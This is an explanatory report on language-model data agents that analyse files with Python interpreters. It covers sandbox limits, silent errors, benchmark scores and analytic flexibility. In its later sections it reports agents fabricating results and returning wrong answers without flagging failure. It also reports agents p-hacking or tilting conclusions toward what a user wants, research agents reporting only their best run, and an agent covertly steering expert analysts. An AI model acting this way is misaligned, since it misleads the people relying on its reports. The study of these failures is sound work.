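# Code-execution data agents: risks and safeguards when language models analyse data with a Python interpreter

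## How a language model analyses data by writing and running Python

A data agent is a language model that analyses data by writing code, having it run and reading the output, over one or more rounds. The code is usually Python, and the program that runs it is called the interpreter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral offer data agents, some inside chat products such as ChatGPT and some as services that other developers use to build their own software. People use them to total sales, clean survey files, draw charts and fit statistical models without writing code themselves.

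### Why the model needs an interpreter

A language model produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. To total ten thousand sales figures without running code, it has to read them all as text and then write out the digits of the answer. It may have learned to do short sums this way, but nothing guarantees that it includes every row, and each extra row adds another chance of error. One line of Python adds up the same column the same way every time, and the result is exact for whole numbers and within a tiny rounding error for decimals.

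The repeatability of code matters about as much as its exactness. Even if a model usually got long sums right without code, its user could check the answer only by doing the sum again. With code, a colleague can read how the answer was calculated, rerun the code on next month's file, or change the one line they disagree with.

Large tables also take up too much of a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), an engineering account of OpenAI's system, warns developers against putting all the data in the prompt, which is expensive and hard for the model to navigate. It suggests telling the model what columns the tables have and what they mean, then letting it fetch the rows it needs.

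The model decides when to run code. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the guide to the interpreter that developers can give to Claude models, Claude runs code for data analysis and for calculations with large numbers or many steps, and answers simple arithmetic directly. If a question is borderline, a user who wants a computation can ask for one explicitly. Anthropic suggests the words "run code to verify this".

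### The example tables

A shop keeps its orders in one file and its customers in another.

| customer_id | amount |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 |
| 3 | 300 |

| customer_id | region |
|---|---|
| 1 | North |
| 2 | South |
| 2 | South |
| 3 | North |

The task is to find revenue by region. The answer is easy to work out by hand, with 400 for North and 200 for South, or 600 in total. Customer 2 appears twice in the second table, as can happen when somebody enters a record again instead of updating it.

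The amounts are in one file and the regions in the other, so a program has to join the two by matching each order to the customer row with the same number. Data agents do this routinely. *Using Data Analysis in ChatGPT*, a guide from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, includes a nearly identical exercise in which ChatGPT joins sales data to a product catalogue and calculates revenue by category.

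### One request, step by step

The user uploads both files and types: what is our revenue by region?

The files go into a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and computing resources the running code can use. In the hosted products, this is a container on the vendor's servers, isolated from other customers' work. The model receives the user's question, the conversation so far and a description of the tools it may call. Depending on the product, it may receive little more of the files than their names. Google's *Code execution* tool for its Gemini models rejects any file larger than the model's context window, which suggests that the whole file enters the model's input. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* automatically puts any file in the model's input into the container too, so the same data can be in both places.

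Next the model typically writes a line of code that prints the column names and first few rows, to show what the files look like. In pandas, the standard Python library for tables, `customers.head()` prints five rows unless the code specifies a different number. Mistral's *Analyze data*, a tutorial for the company's Le Chat assistant, recommends clear headers because the model relies on them to understand the structure of the data. The customer table here has only four rows, so the preview shows all of it, including the duplicate. If the table had forty thousand rows, the preview would show only the headers and the first five rows, and would not reveal a customer who appears twice further down.

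Then it writes the analysis:

```python
joined = orders.merge(customers, on="customer_id")
print(joined.groupby("region")["amount"].sum())
```

At this point the code is only text. The model proposes a call to the interpreter but, as Xu and colleagues stress, cannot execute it. The platform passes the code to the container and runs it there. The variable `joined` now holds a table in the interpreter's memory, but the model has not received any of its rows, because it can access only what the code prints or saves, and this code prints only the totals.

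The tool result is the text, error or file that the model receives after its code has run. For Claude, Anthropic returns the printed output, any error messages, and a return code, which is zero for success and nonzero for failure. The platform also returns a list of the files that the code saved for the user, but Claude does not see that list. Anthropic therefore advises developers who depend on receiving a file to have Claude print the contents of the output folder in the same command, so that it can confirm the file is there. The model may also miss part of a long output. In OpenAI's system, the model sets a cap on the output of each command, and the platform keeps the beginning and end and marks where it cut the middle. A model that prints five thousand rows may read only those at the top and bottom.

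The model then either revises its code or answers. If the customer file had called its first column `id`, the join would have stopped with an error about a missing column, and the model could have corrected the name and tried again. A signalled failure is a failed tool call whose result shows that it failed, and data agents recover from many of these without the user noticing. OpenAI describes a model that "can keep rewriting and running that code until it succeeds"; Google allows up to five new attempts after an error. Success here means that the code ran to the end. The two lines above run to the end at the first attempt, but the second row for customer 2 makes their answer wrong.

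The model also writes the final reply. If the tool result contains "400", the model usually writes "400" in its reply, but this depends on the model copying the number correctly. In a long job, the rounds of code and output fill the context window. OpenAI's system then compacts the conversation, as Xu and colleagues explain, and the model continues from a condensed version of the earlier rounds together with the more valuable parts of the original.

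To find out what happened during an analysis, a user needs the execution record, which is the stored code, inputs, outputs and errors of every run behind the answer. Chat products show at least part of this record. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, the help page for ordinary users, recommends reviewing the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result. It also warns that ChatGPT may not analyse all of a file that is too large or badly structured, even when the upload succeeds.

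### From prompting technique to product

Having a language model write Python for an interpreter to run began as a way of prompting models to do mathematics. In late 2022, Gao and colleagues published *PAL: Program-aided Language Models*, in which a model answered word problems by writing short Python programs and the interpreter's output was taken as the answer. Chen and colleagues published *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, which used the same approach, within days. Earlier prompting methods had the model do the calculations in prose as part of its reasoning, while these two had the interpreter do them.

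OpenAI turned this into a product in 2023, when it launched Code Interpreter in ChatGPT. Users could upload files, and the model could read the result of one run before writing the next. OpenAI later renamed the feature Advanced Data Analysis but kept the old name in its service for developers. Anthropic moved more slowly. Willison (2025) reports in *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter* that in October 2024 the company gave its Claude app an analysis tool that ran JavaScript in the user's browser, and that in September 2025 it added a container on its servers where Claude could run Python and shell commands, which are text commands that operate a computer directly.

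### What the hosted interpreters allow

The table below covers five hosted interpreters, four for developers and one for ordinary ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Shell* is newer than Code Interpreter and gives the model a full command line. "Not stated" means that the vendor's guide to the tool doesn't cover that point.

| Tool | Languages | What carries over between requests | Time limit on a run | Extra packages | Network access |
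|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude API | Python, Bash | Files, if the developer reuses the container; variables too in newer versions | 90 seconds per block of code in one mode; otherwise a maximum without a figure | No | None |
| OpenAI, Code Interpreter | Python | Files and variables, until 20 minutes pass without use | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, hosted shell | Python, Node.js, Java, PHP, Ruby, Go | Files, while the container is active | Not stated | Yes, from sites the developer allows | Off by default |
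| Google, Gemini API | Python | Not stated | 30 seconds | No | Not stated |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Python | Variables, within a session | Not stated | Not stated | No external web requests |

Memory also limits how much data the model can analyse, since pandas normally loads a whole table at once. Anthropic gives each container 5 GiB. OpenAI's Code Interpreter offers from 1 GB to 64 GB, and *OpenAI Code Interpreter* (Breuss) gives the price of a session as $0.03 for the smallest size and $1.92 for the largest.

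A conversation can continue after its data has been lost. When an OpenAI container expires, its files and Python variables are permanently deleted. The chat still mentions a table called `joined`, but new code that refers to it will produce an error. Claude's API starts a new container for every request unless the developer passes back the identifier of the old one. Anthropic also warns that when a developer connects a second environment for running code, Claude sometimes assumes that the two share files and variables.

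A single table cell can't fully describe network access. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT's Python environment cannot make web requests. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 2026), the software developer Simon Willison reports that in January 2026 the container could not open outside connections itself, but it could install Python and JavaScript packages through a proxy that OpenAI ran. A separate tool could download a file from the web into the container. ChatGPT could also run Bash and about ten other languages. Willison could find no documentation for any of these features.

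Internet access can also differ between two products from the same company. Claude's API tool has none, whereas the Claude app that Willison tested in September 2025 could install packages and reach GitHub. Anthropic limited the app's connections with an allowlist, a list of the only sites the code could reach, and requests to other sites were refused. Anthropic may have changed the list since then.

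Google's newer managed agents, which run in longer-lived sandboxes, restrict code even less. Google's *Environments in managed agents* describes how a developer can start a fresh sandbox or return to an old one with its files and packages intact, and can add network rules. Schmid, in *Gemini Managed Agents*, writes that these sandboxes have unrestricted outbound access unless the developer sets an allowlist. His guide is on a personal site, and Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* says that package installation depends on network access, so a developer would be wise to test the default before adding private data. Testing also makes sense for the other products, because last winter's network access is weak evidence of what code can reach now.

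### Where the loop can go wrong

The code can finish without an error message and still give a wrong answer, which is called a silent error. The model can report a value even though the run failed or never took place, which is called a fabricated result. A file can contain text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user, an attack called prompt injection. The code can also reach files or networks it should not, which makes it possible for data to leave the place where it is meant to stay, known as exfiltration.

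## Analyses that run without error but give wrong answers

The shop's two lines of code run without an error and print 400 for North and 400 for South, but the figure for South should be 200.

Customer 2 placed a single order, for 200, but has two rows in the customer table. A join creates one row for every pair of rows that match, so this order matches twice and the joined table contains it twice:

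| customer_id | amount | region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | North |
| 2 | 200 | South |
| 2 | 200 | South |
| 3 | 300 | North |

The second line of code adds up these amounts correctly, and arrives at 800 for a shop that took 600.

pandas gives no warning, because a join that repeats rows is often what the analyst wants. A customer who has placed five orders should match all five. The code is the same whether a row repeats because somebody bought twice or because somebody typed a record twice.

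The result also looks reasonable. The average order in the joined table is 200 (800 divided by four rows), the same as the correct average (600 divided by three), so a user who compares it with a typical order will find nothing wrong. The model has no better evidence of the mistake, because the tool result contains two plausible totals and a return code of zero, with no error message that could prompt another attempt.

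### The main kinds of silent error

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sorts silent errors into five categories: wrong choice of data, wrong transformation, wrong calculation, wrong output, and fabricated or unsupported data.

An agent can read the wrong file or column, or count the wrong rows. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed the language of each book and looked in the description column, although the language was in the details column.

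Transformations, such as joins, reshape data before the calculation. The shop's join added a row, but joins can also remove rows. In an example from Yan and colleagues, an agent lost a whole year of data by using an inner join, which keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables. In another, an agent was asked to put two top-five rankings side by side, but its code didn't specify which rows belonged together. Each row of one ranking matched all five rows of the other, which produced a well-formed table of 25 rows.

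Extracting values from text can also give wrong answers without raising an error. Agents usually do it with regular expressions, patterns that match sequences of characters. Ma and colleagues describe a pattern for MALE that also matched the end of FEMALE and so recorded the wrong sex. Another pattern, meant to find a book's year of publication, matched part of its ISBN (identification number).

A calculation can be arithmetically correct and still use the wrong definition. Ma and colleagues give the example of an agent that had to find the average rating of books from each decade. It averaged the books' average ratings when it should have averaged the individual reviews. If one book has a single five-star review and another has nine three-star reviews, the average of the two books' averages is 4.0, but the average of the ten reviews is 3.2. Many financial calculations also depend on using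 the right definition. Stock volatility, for instance, has to be calculated from prices adjusted for splits and dividends, because a two-for-one split halves the price of a share without costing its owner anything.

Finally, the agent can find the right value but report it in the wrong format. North's share of the shop's revenue is two thirds. If the agent writes 0.67 in a column headed "percent", a reader or another program may read it as 0.67%.

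### How often silent errors happen

Yan and colleagues audited the failures of DS-STAR, a data agent that examines the files before it starts and repeatedly checks its plan against the results of its code. They ran it on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with known answers). KramaBench has 104 tasks on large collections of mixed files, in fields from archaeology to law. DA-Code has 500 tasks in data cleaning, machine learning and exploratory analysis, and DABStep has 450 questions about financial data.

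DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of the tasks. In 405 of those runs (69.8%), it returned a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a failure. It returned nothing on 84 tasks, so silent errors were almost five times as common as missing results.

The 69.8% is a share of failures, and the risk to someone who has received an answer is lower. Of the tasks on which DS-STAR delivered something substantive, 41.8% ended in a silent error. Wrong scope or selection accounted for 17.6% of these tasks, wrong transformation for 12.4%, and wrong calculations, wrong outputs and fabricated data together for about 12%.

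All these runs used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A stronger model would probably fail less often, but the improvement may be modest. When Yan and colleagues switched DS-STAR to GPT-5.6 Luna, its KramaBench score rose only from 0.484 to 0.530. The audit may also undercount silent errors, because it covers only runs that scored zero, and some tasks give partial credit to partly wrong answers.

Yan and colleagues had a stake in DS-STAR's failures because they were comparing it with RADAR, their own system for checking an agent's operations as it works. But DS-STAR had the lowest share of tasks ending in a silent error or no delivery among the six existing agents they tested, at 46.4%, compared with 83.0% for the highest.

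Data agents can give wrong answers even when they have the right files. When Yan and colleagues gave DS-STAR exactly the files it needed for each KramaBench task, its score with DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 0.484 to 0.580. The agent still had to choose the right rows, combine them properly and calculate the right quantity.

### Where agents go wrong in the Data Agent Benchmark

Ma and colleagues built the Data Agent Benchmark after about two months of interviews and analysis with six companies developing data agents. The companies described four recurring difficulties: their data was stored in several database systems, identifiers for the same thing had different formats, some values appeared only inside free text, and many questions required specialist knowledge that the data did not contain.

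The companies' data was private, so the researchers introduced the same faults into public datasets. They gave a book the identifier `bid_123` in one table and `bref_123` in another. They rewrote contract values so that one row contained "1.5M" and another spelled the number out in words. They calculated the correct answers from the unaltered datasets.

The first version, from March 2026, had 54 questions about 12 datasets, and the current one has 104 questions about 17. Ma and colleagues ran three agents on the current version, five times per question. GPT-5.5 answered correctly on 57% of attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 48%. GPT-5.5 answered 70% of the questions correctly at least once. The gap comes from questions that it answered correctly on some attempts but not others, and a user who asks only once cannot tell whether the answer they received is correct.

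To find out why agents failed, two of the researchers read 30 failed runs, all on questions about book reviews, and defined five failure modes:

- The agent makes no attempt to answer.
- The plan is wrong, so even perfect execution would give a wrong answer.
- The plan is right, but the agent takes data from the wrong table or column.
- The plan and the data are right, but the code carries out the plan incorrectly.
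- The run ends in a runtime error, such as a timeout.

Runtime errors were rare across all 1,560 runs. The researchers had GPT-5 classify 196 runs that finished with a wrong answer, then repeated the classification with GPT-5.4.

| Failure mode | Share according to GPT-5 | Share according to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect implementation | 57% | 44% |
| Incorrect plan | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong data selection | 11% | 13% |
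| No attempt | 1% | 1% |

The ranking of the four causes of error is more reliable than the percentages. A researcher who reviewed 30 of GPT-5's classifications fully agreed with 20 and disagreed with seven, but both models attributed most wrong answers to the plan or the code, and few to the choice of table or column.

This seems to conflict with the DS-STAR audit, in which scope or selection was the most common error, but the two groups classify errors differently. Yan and colleagues put errors of scope and selection in one category, while Ma and colleagues count restricting the data without being asked to as a bad plan. Ma and colleagues also gave their agents a description of every database, whereas an agent working on KramaBench normally has to search a large collection for the relevant files.

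*Evals for Data Agents*, a summary of a talk by Shankar about the benchmark, reports that agents often wrote a plan first and kept to it even after the data contradicted it.

Implementation errors often came from regular expressions. All three agents scored zero on the patents dataset, where dates appear in many styles, such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and none of the patterns the agents wrote covered them all. When a pattern misses a date, the code normally runs without error, but the row has no date and may be left out of the count.

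Warning agents about the damaged data helped little. In the main test, each agent received a file of hints that described the damage, and removing the file changed no agent's average score by more than four percentage points. On one question about customer records, an agent had the right answer but replaced it with a wrong one because of a hint about damaged identifiers that applied to other questions.

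Ma and colleagues report that, on a dataset of federal spending, agents without the hints never discovered that the award numbers were damaged. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 22.7 tool calls per attempt without the hints and 48.9 with them. A short run with no apparent difficulty can therefore mean that the agent missed the problem. Without the hints, GPT-5.5's accuracy on this dataset fell from 50% to 38%, but the other two agents improved slightly.

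### Few errors along the way, many wrong answers at the end

*AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers compare how smoothly an agent's code runs with how good its final answers are. The benchmark has 344 tasks in 15 fields, of which 102 come from the business of the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. A language model drafted the other 242, and experts revised them. An average task involves six files and almost 500 MB of data.

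The researchers tested three models in each of four harnesses, the software that runs a model's code and returns the results to it. The best of the twelve combinations, the model Kimi-K2.5 in OpenAI's Codex, averaged 48.8%. Some tasks give partial credit, so this score is not the share of tasks the agent completed perfectly.

In eleven of the twelve combinations, at least 88% of the steps ran successfully, but none of the eleven scored above 47.1%. The top-scoring combination had by far the lowest rate of successful steps, 59.5%, because it tried many approaches and used the errors to correct itself. An execution record with few error messages is therefore very weak evidence that the answer is right.

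The largest share of failures came from what Sun and colleagues call data analysis, which includes checking data, summarising it and calculating statistics. The tasks required another kind of work more often. Among individual skills, the agents scored lowest on aligning and merging data, creating histograms and cleaning text. A language model categorised the failures and assigned the scores, so the ranking is approximate, but merging and text extraction also cause many of the errors that Ma and colleagues describe.

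More computing time would not have solved the problem. Fewer than 0.6% of tasks exceeded the overall limits on steps or running time, and when the researchers raised a limit and reran the tasks that had hit it, scores did not improve significantly. The subject affected scores much more. The best combination for each field scored 74.0% on monitoring loan risk but 25.0% on real estate, where tasks require aligning several sources and involve complicated measures.

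### Scores of newer models

Newer models have done much better on the original 54 questions of the Data Agent Benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.51% in the benchmark's own reference setup. Torres and Mills (2026), in *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension*, report that Claude Opus 5 scored 84.13% in a harness built by their company, Permute, and 94.67% with an added system that organises the data before the model receives it. The latter score was the highest of 40 entries on the leaderboard at the time. Torres and Mills say outsiders validated their results, but the code is proprietary.

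These figures are not comparable with GPT-5.5's 57% on the current version. Ma and colleagues separately tested the 54 questions that were cheapest to run, from 12 datasets, and these appear to be the original 54 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60% on them and 52% on all 104, so the newer questions are probably harder. Permute's result shows that some apparent barriers can be overcome. If the two sets of 54 are the same, its system must have answered some of the patent questions correctly, because each dataset counts for a twelfth of the score and failing every question in one would have kept the score below 92%.

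Three other tests give a less uniform picture. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, keeps its questions private to limit the chance that models have trained on them, and runs each of 80 tasks five times. *DSAgentBench* tests whole data-science projects on a real computer, where an agent can also fail by operating the software badly. Hex, which sells data-analysis software, modelled the 100 private tasks described in *Introducing DataBench* on its customers' vague requests. Claude Fable 5 scored 85 out of 100 on them, and Claude Opus 5, at its high effort setting, led Hex's ranking.

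| Benchmark | Highest score | Model and system | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Agent Benchmark, original 54 questions | 94.67% | Claude Opus 5 with Permute's system | Torres and Mills |
| Data Agent Benchmark, current 104 questions | 57% | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Ma and colleagues |
| AgenticDataBench | 48.8% | Kimi-K2.5 in Codex | Sun and colleagues |
| KramaBench, agent finds the files | 73.8% | GPT-5.6 Luna with RADAR | Yan and colleagues |
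| Private data-analyst tasks | 54% | Claude Opus 5 | Artificial Analysis |
| DSAgentBench | 56.7% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | *DSAgentBench* |

The scores depend on both the model and its harness. When every system used GPT-5.6 Luna, KramaBench scores ranged from 22.1% for the simplest system to 73.8% for the best. Human experts scored 76.8% on the same tasks, and most of the other systems scored far lower.

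Results for DABStep differ even more. Hex cites a score of 89% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, whereas DS-STAR with DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 32.9% in tests by Yan and colleagues. This may be partly because the public ranking mixes results of different quality. According to Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard*, new submissions go on an unvalidated list, and the organisers have stopped taking validation requests while they prepare a second version.

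### What benchmark scores leave out

A benchmark's answer key can be wrong. Ma and colleagues cite annotation error rates of 52.8% and 62.8% in BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow, two widely used benchmarks in which a model translates a question into a database query. Where the key is wrong, an agent may be marked wrong for a correct answer or given credit for repeating the annotator's mistake. Hex cites a score of 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Spider 2.0, but that score is hard to interpret if more than half the entries in one version of the benchmark contain errors.

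Marking can also be too strict or too generous. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard*, a leaderboard for agents that reproduce the results of published papers, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better after its harness was changed and a few grading errors were corrected by hand. The Data Agent Benchmark can be too generous, because its marking scripts accept any response that contains the correct answer, even if it also contains incorrect information. Some of the answers counted in the 57% could therefore have misled a reader.

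Benchmark questions are also clearer than most questions people ask at work. Ma and colleagues needed a single correct answer to mark against, so they rewrote every ambiguous question until their reviewers agreed on what it meant, and left out open-ended ones such as why sales are falling. Hex instead kept its questions vague and uses a language model as the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol marks each response three times against a detailed description of a good answer, and the majority decides. This allows more realistic questions, but the scores depend on Hex's view of good analysis.

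One of Hex's questions is how order volume and booked value are changing in each sales channel. The fictional company in the test records two dates for each order, which diverge during a change of systems. It includes cancelled orders in booked value, a convention explained in its documents. It renamed its mobile channel without updating old records, so the channel appears as both `mobile` and `mobile_app`. Five of its columns could plausibly mean revenue. The company's standard definition uses one of them, but its finance department means another by "booked value".

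A wrong choice on any of these points produces a clean table and no error. Agents can often find the right choice if the data or documents contain the necessary information. In a related task, 31 of 32 tested configurations noticed the renamed channel and corrected the trend. But many companies never write such definitions down. If the shop's owner subtracts refunds from revenue and has told nobody, the model cannot discover this from a table of orders. In other cases there is no settled definition, and competent analysts would make different choices from one another.

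Hex's agents did worse as the questions demanded more judgement. They averaged 75% on direct questions, 66% on open-ended tasks and 54% on ten tasks where the obvious answer was wrong. Higher effort settings did not reliably help. Claude Opus 5 scored lower at its two highest settings than at the one below them, partly because it sometimes moved from a simple correct answer to a complicated wrong one.

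The data cannot answer some questions, but agents tend to answer them anyway. Hex asked Claude Opus 5 whether shipping an order in several boxes causes more support requests. The model counted the boxes and requests correctly, but it concluded that each extra box caused more complaints and made a confident recommendation. The fictional warehouse splits orders when stock is short or scattered, and those stock problems cause delays and complaints by themselves, so the data fit both explanations equally well.

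## Different defensible analyses of the same data

Suppose the shop's owner sent a free-delivery coupon to some customers and wants to know whether it made them spend more. Four orders with the coupon came to 110, 120, 130 and 640. Four orders without it came to 100, 110, 120 and 150.

| Analysis | With coupon | Without coupon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all orders | 250 | 120 | 130 |
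| Average, leaving out the order for 640 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Median (middle value) of all orders | 125 | 115 | 10 |

All three calculations are correct. An analyst who cares about total revenue would keep the order for 640, because the shop received the money. An analyst who wants to know how a typical customer responds could reasonably drop it or use the median. An analyst cannot tell from the eight orders alone which analysis is best.

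A realistic analysis involves many such choices. The agent might control for region by comparing orders with and without the coupon within each region. It might leave out cancelled orders, treat returning customers separately, or fit a curve instead of a straight line. Ten yes-or-no choices that combine freely allow 2^10, or 1,024, different analyses.

### How repeated testing produces false positives

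Researchers often judge a result by its p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. If the coupon does nothing, a single sound test therefore has a 5% chance of producing a significant result, called a false positive.

Each test of a useless coupon has a 95% chance of correctly showing no effect. The chance that ten independent tests all show no effect is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. That chance rises to 64% with 20 tests and over 99% with 100. An analyst who runs many tests and reports only the significant one is p-hacking, even if they don't mean to deceive anyone.

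Analyses of the same dataset are not independent, because they use mostly the same rows. The chance of at least one false positive across ten analyses therefore depends on how much their results vary together, as well as on how many analyses there are. The chance would stay at 5% if all ten always agreed, and would be about 23% if they varied as much as five independent tests. It usually lies between 5% and 40%, which is the figure for ten independent tests.

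Some choices raise the risk without adding to the number of analyses. A two-sided test checks for a difference in either direction, while a one-sided test checks only in a direction that the analyst names beforehand. If the effect lies in that direction, the one-sided p-value is normally half the two-sided one. An agent that picks a one-sided test after seeing higher spending with the coupon can turn a p-value of 0.08 into 0.04. Even a single analysis can mislead if the analyst would have chosen another one had the data looked different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the "garden of forking paths".

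Human analysts have always been able to run many analyses and report only one, but each extra analysis took time. A data agent can write a loop that runs 1,024 analyses of a small table in minutes, then present just one of them.

### Human teams with the same data

In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, meaning almost three times the odds. The median was 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine did not.

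Peer ratings of the analyses' quality did not account for the differences between the teams, according to the abstract reprinted in RealKM's *2018's top 100 journal articles* (2019). Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that such variation may be difficult to avoid, even for experts with honest intentions.

A larger study by Breznau and colleagues had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ran from strongly negative to strongly positive. Researchers disagree about how much the teams' own opinions affected their results. The original study found only a weak link, but a later reanalysis found that teams' views on immigration were associated with the models they chose and the results they reported. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared the 24 teams most opposed to immigration with 24 neutral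 ones. The opposed teams had slightly more negative estimates, but two teams in each group concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

### Thousands of AI analysts

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated this kind of study with data agents. They used three datasets: the red-card data, a randomised trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American election surveys that record how much television news people watch. They told every agent which quantity to estimate, so that results could not differ merely because the agents had measured different things, and left all other choices to the agents.

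Four models analysed the data under five prompts. One prompt was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as true. A fourth told the agent to search exhaustively for the analysis that most favoured the hypothesis, using one-sided tests and no correction for multiple testing. The fifth and most extreme added, in capitals, that the agent must maximise the evidence and that the user did not care how.

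Another language model audited the complete transcripts of all 4,946 runs and approved 3,303. On the election data, even the approved analyses differed in the direction of the effect they found. They also differed in the number of control variables, the type of regression, and how they calculated uncertainty and combined survey years.

Agents given the most extreme prompt supported the hypothesis more often than agents given the sceptical prompt, by 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 on the programming trial. Describing the hypothesis as true or false had a modest effect. Bertran and colleagues infer that users will shift the results a little by mentioning what they expect to find, and can shift them a lot by explicitly or repeatedly asking for supporting evidence.

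The audit removed many of the most aggressive analyses, which narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it.

| Model | Runs that failed the audit, neutral prompt | Runs that failed the audit, most extreme prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 48% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 84% |

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's skill from its integrity under pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was easily the most reliable of the four models tested under a neutral prompt, but almost half its runs failed when the prompt demanded a particular answer. The auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have missed the same errors as the agents it judged. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

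### When the user wants a particular answer

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question to two newer agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent completed 20 runs under each of three prompts. In each run, the agent had to produce a written plan, the code, a table of estimates and a conclusion.

Under the neutral prompt, the agents mostly agreed with the human teams that the evidence for the hypothesis was weak. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run and as many as 107, compared with about 18 per run for Codex and 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy did not detectably change their estimates or conclusions.

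The third prompt told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

| Agent and prompt | Estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | Runs that concluded in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to select supporting results | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to select supporting results | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

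Claude Code reached a different conclusion based on similar estimates, without finding much more evidence for the hypothesis. A reviewer who checked only the numbers would have missed this. A colleague who received only the written conclusion could be misled, even if the user who typed that instruction was not.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans specified what would count as support, for instance significant negative effects for at least four of six survey questions. Under the selective prompt, only eight did. But this explanation seems incomplete, because their counts imply that at least six of the eight runs with a rule reached a favourable conclusion, as did at least ten of the 12 without one. In one run with a rule, Claude Code acknowledged that the answer depended on the choice of summary,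 then preferred a loose count to the test its plan called for, which was not significant.

The experiment tested two agents on one question, and only one agent changed its conclusions much. The exact instruction is also unclear, because the methods section describes the third prompt as a request to audit an earlier study that had found no effect. Bertran and colleagues cite a working paper on the same problem, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* by Asher and colleagues, as evidence that models can tailor their conclusions to what a researcher seems to want.

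Agents have also reported results selectively while carrying out whole research projects. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write up the results. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, both ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. Shah said it took a lot of sleuthing to discover this.

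An agent may influence analytical choices even when a human expert makes them. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced analysts use Claude Code to assess an advice programme for farms, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. For each of four choices, such as how to measure productivity, the researchers secretly assigned the agent a random preference between two reasonable options. The analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Those who had already stated a different preference switched in 60% of cases. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% credited the agent.

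The effect on the final advice was smaller. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. According to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, the Anthropic researchers deliberately gave the agent strong preferences, so an ordinary agent may influence people less.

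### Fixing the analysis plan in advance

An analyst can write down the choices before seeing any results. For the coupon, the analyst would specify which orders to include, how to handle very large ones, which variables to control for, which test to run and what result would count as an effect. If the analyst then runs that one test and reports it whatever the outcome, the chance of a false positive returns to 5%.

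A detailed plan can also make agents agree more closely. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the published method of one team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's figure, and the choices the team had not documented did not change the conclusion.

Agents do not always follow their own plans. In the immigration experiment, every Claude Code run under the neutral prompt produced more estimates than its plan implied, 2.6 times as many on average. Every Codex plan implied at least 14 estimates, but three runs returned only two each. The user should keep a copy of the plan that the agent cannot edit and compare the final answer with it.

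A data agent normally opens the file before doing anything else, which makes it harder to fix the analysis plan before the agent sees the data. A user can give it only the column names while it writes the plan, or give it half the orders to explore and keep the other half for a final test. The reserved half has to stay out of the sandbox until then. It gives a fair test only once, because if the agent revises its analysis after seeing the result, the reserved orders have become part of the search. Splitting the data also leaves fewer orders for the final test, which makes a real effect easier to miss.

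A plan does not show that its choices were the best ones. If the owner had decided in advance to average all eight orders, the difference would be 130, and it would still depend entirely on one customer.

### Running every reasonable analysis

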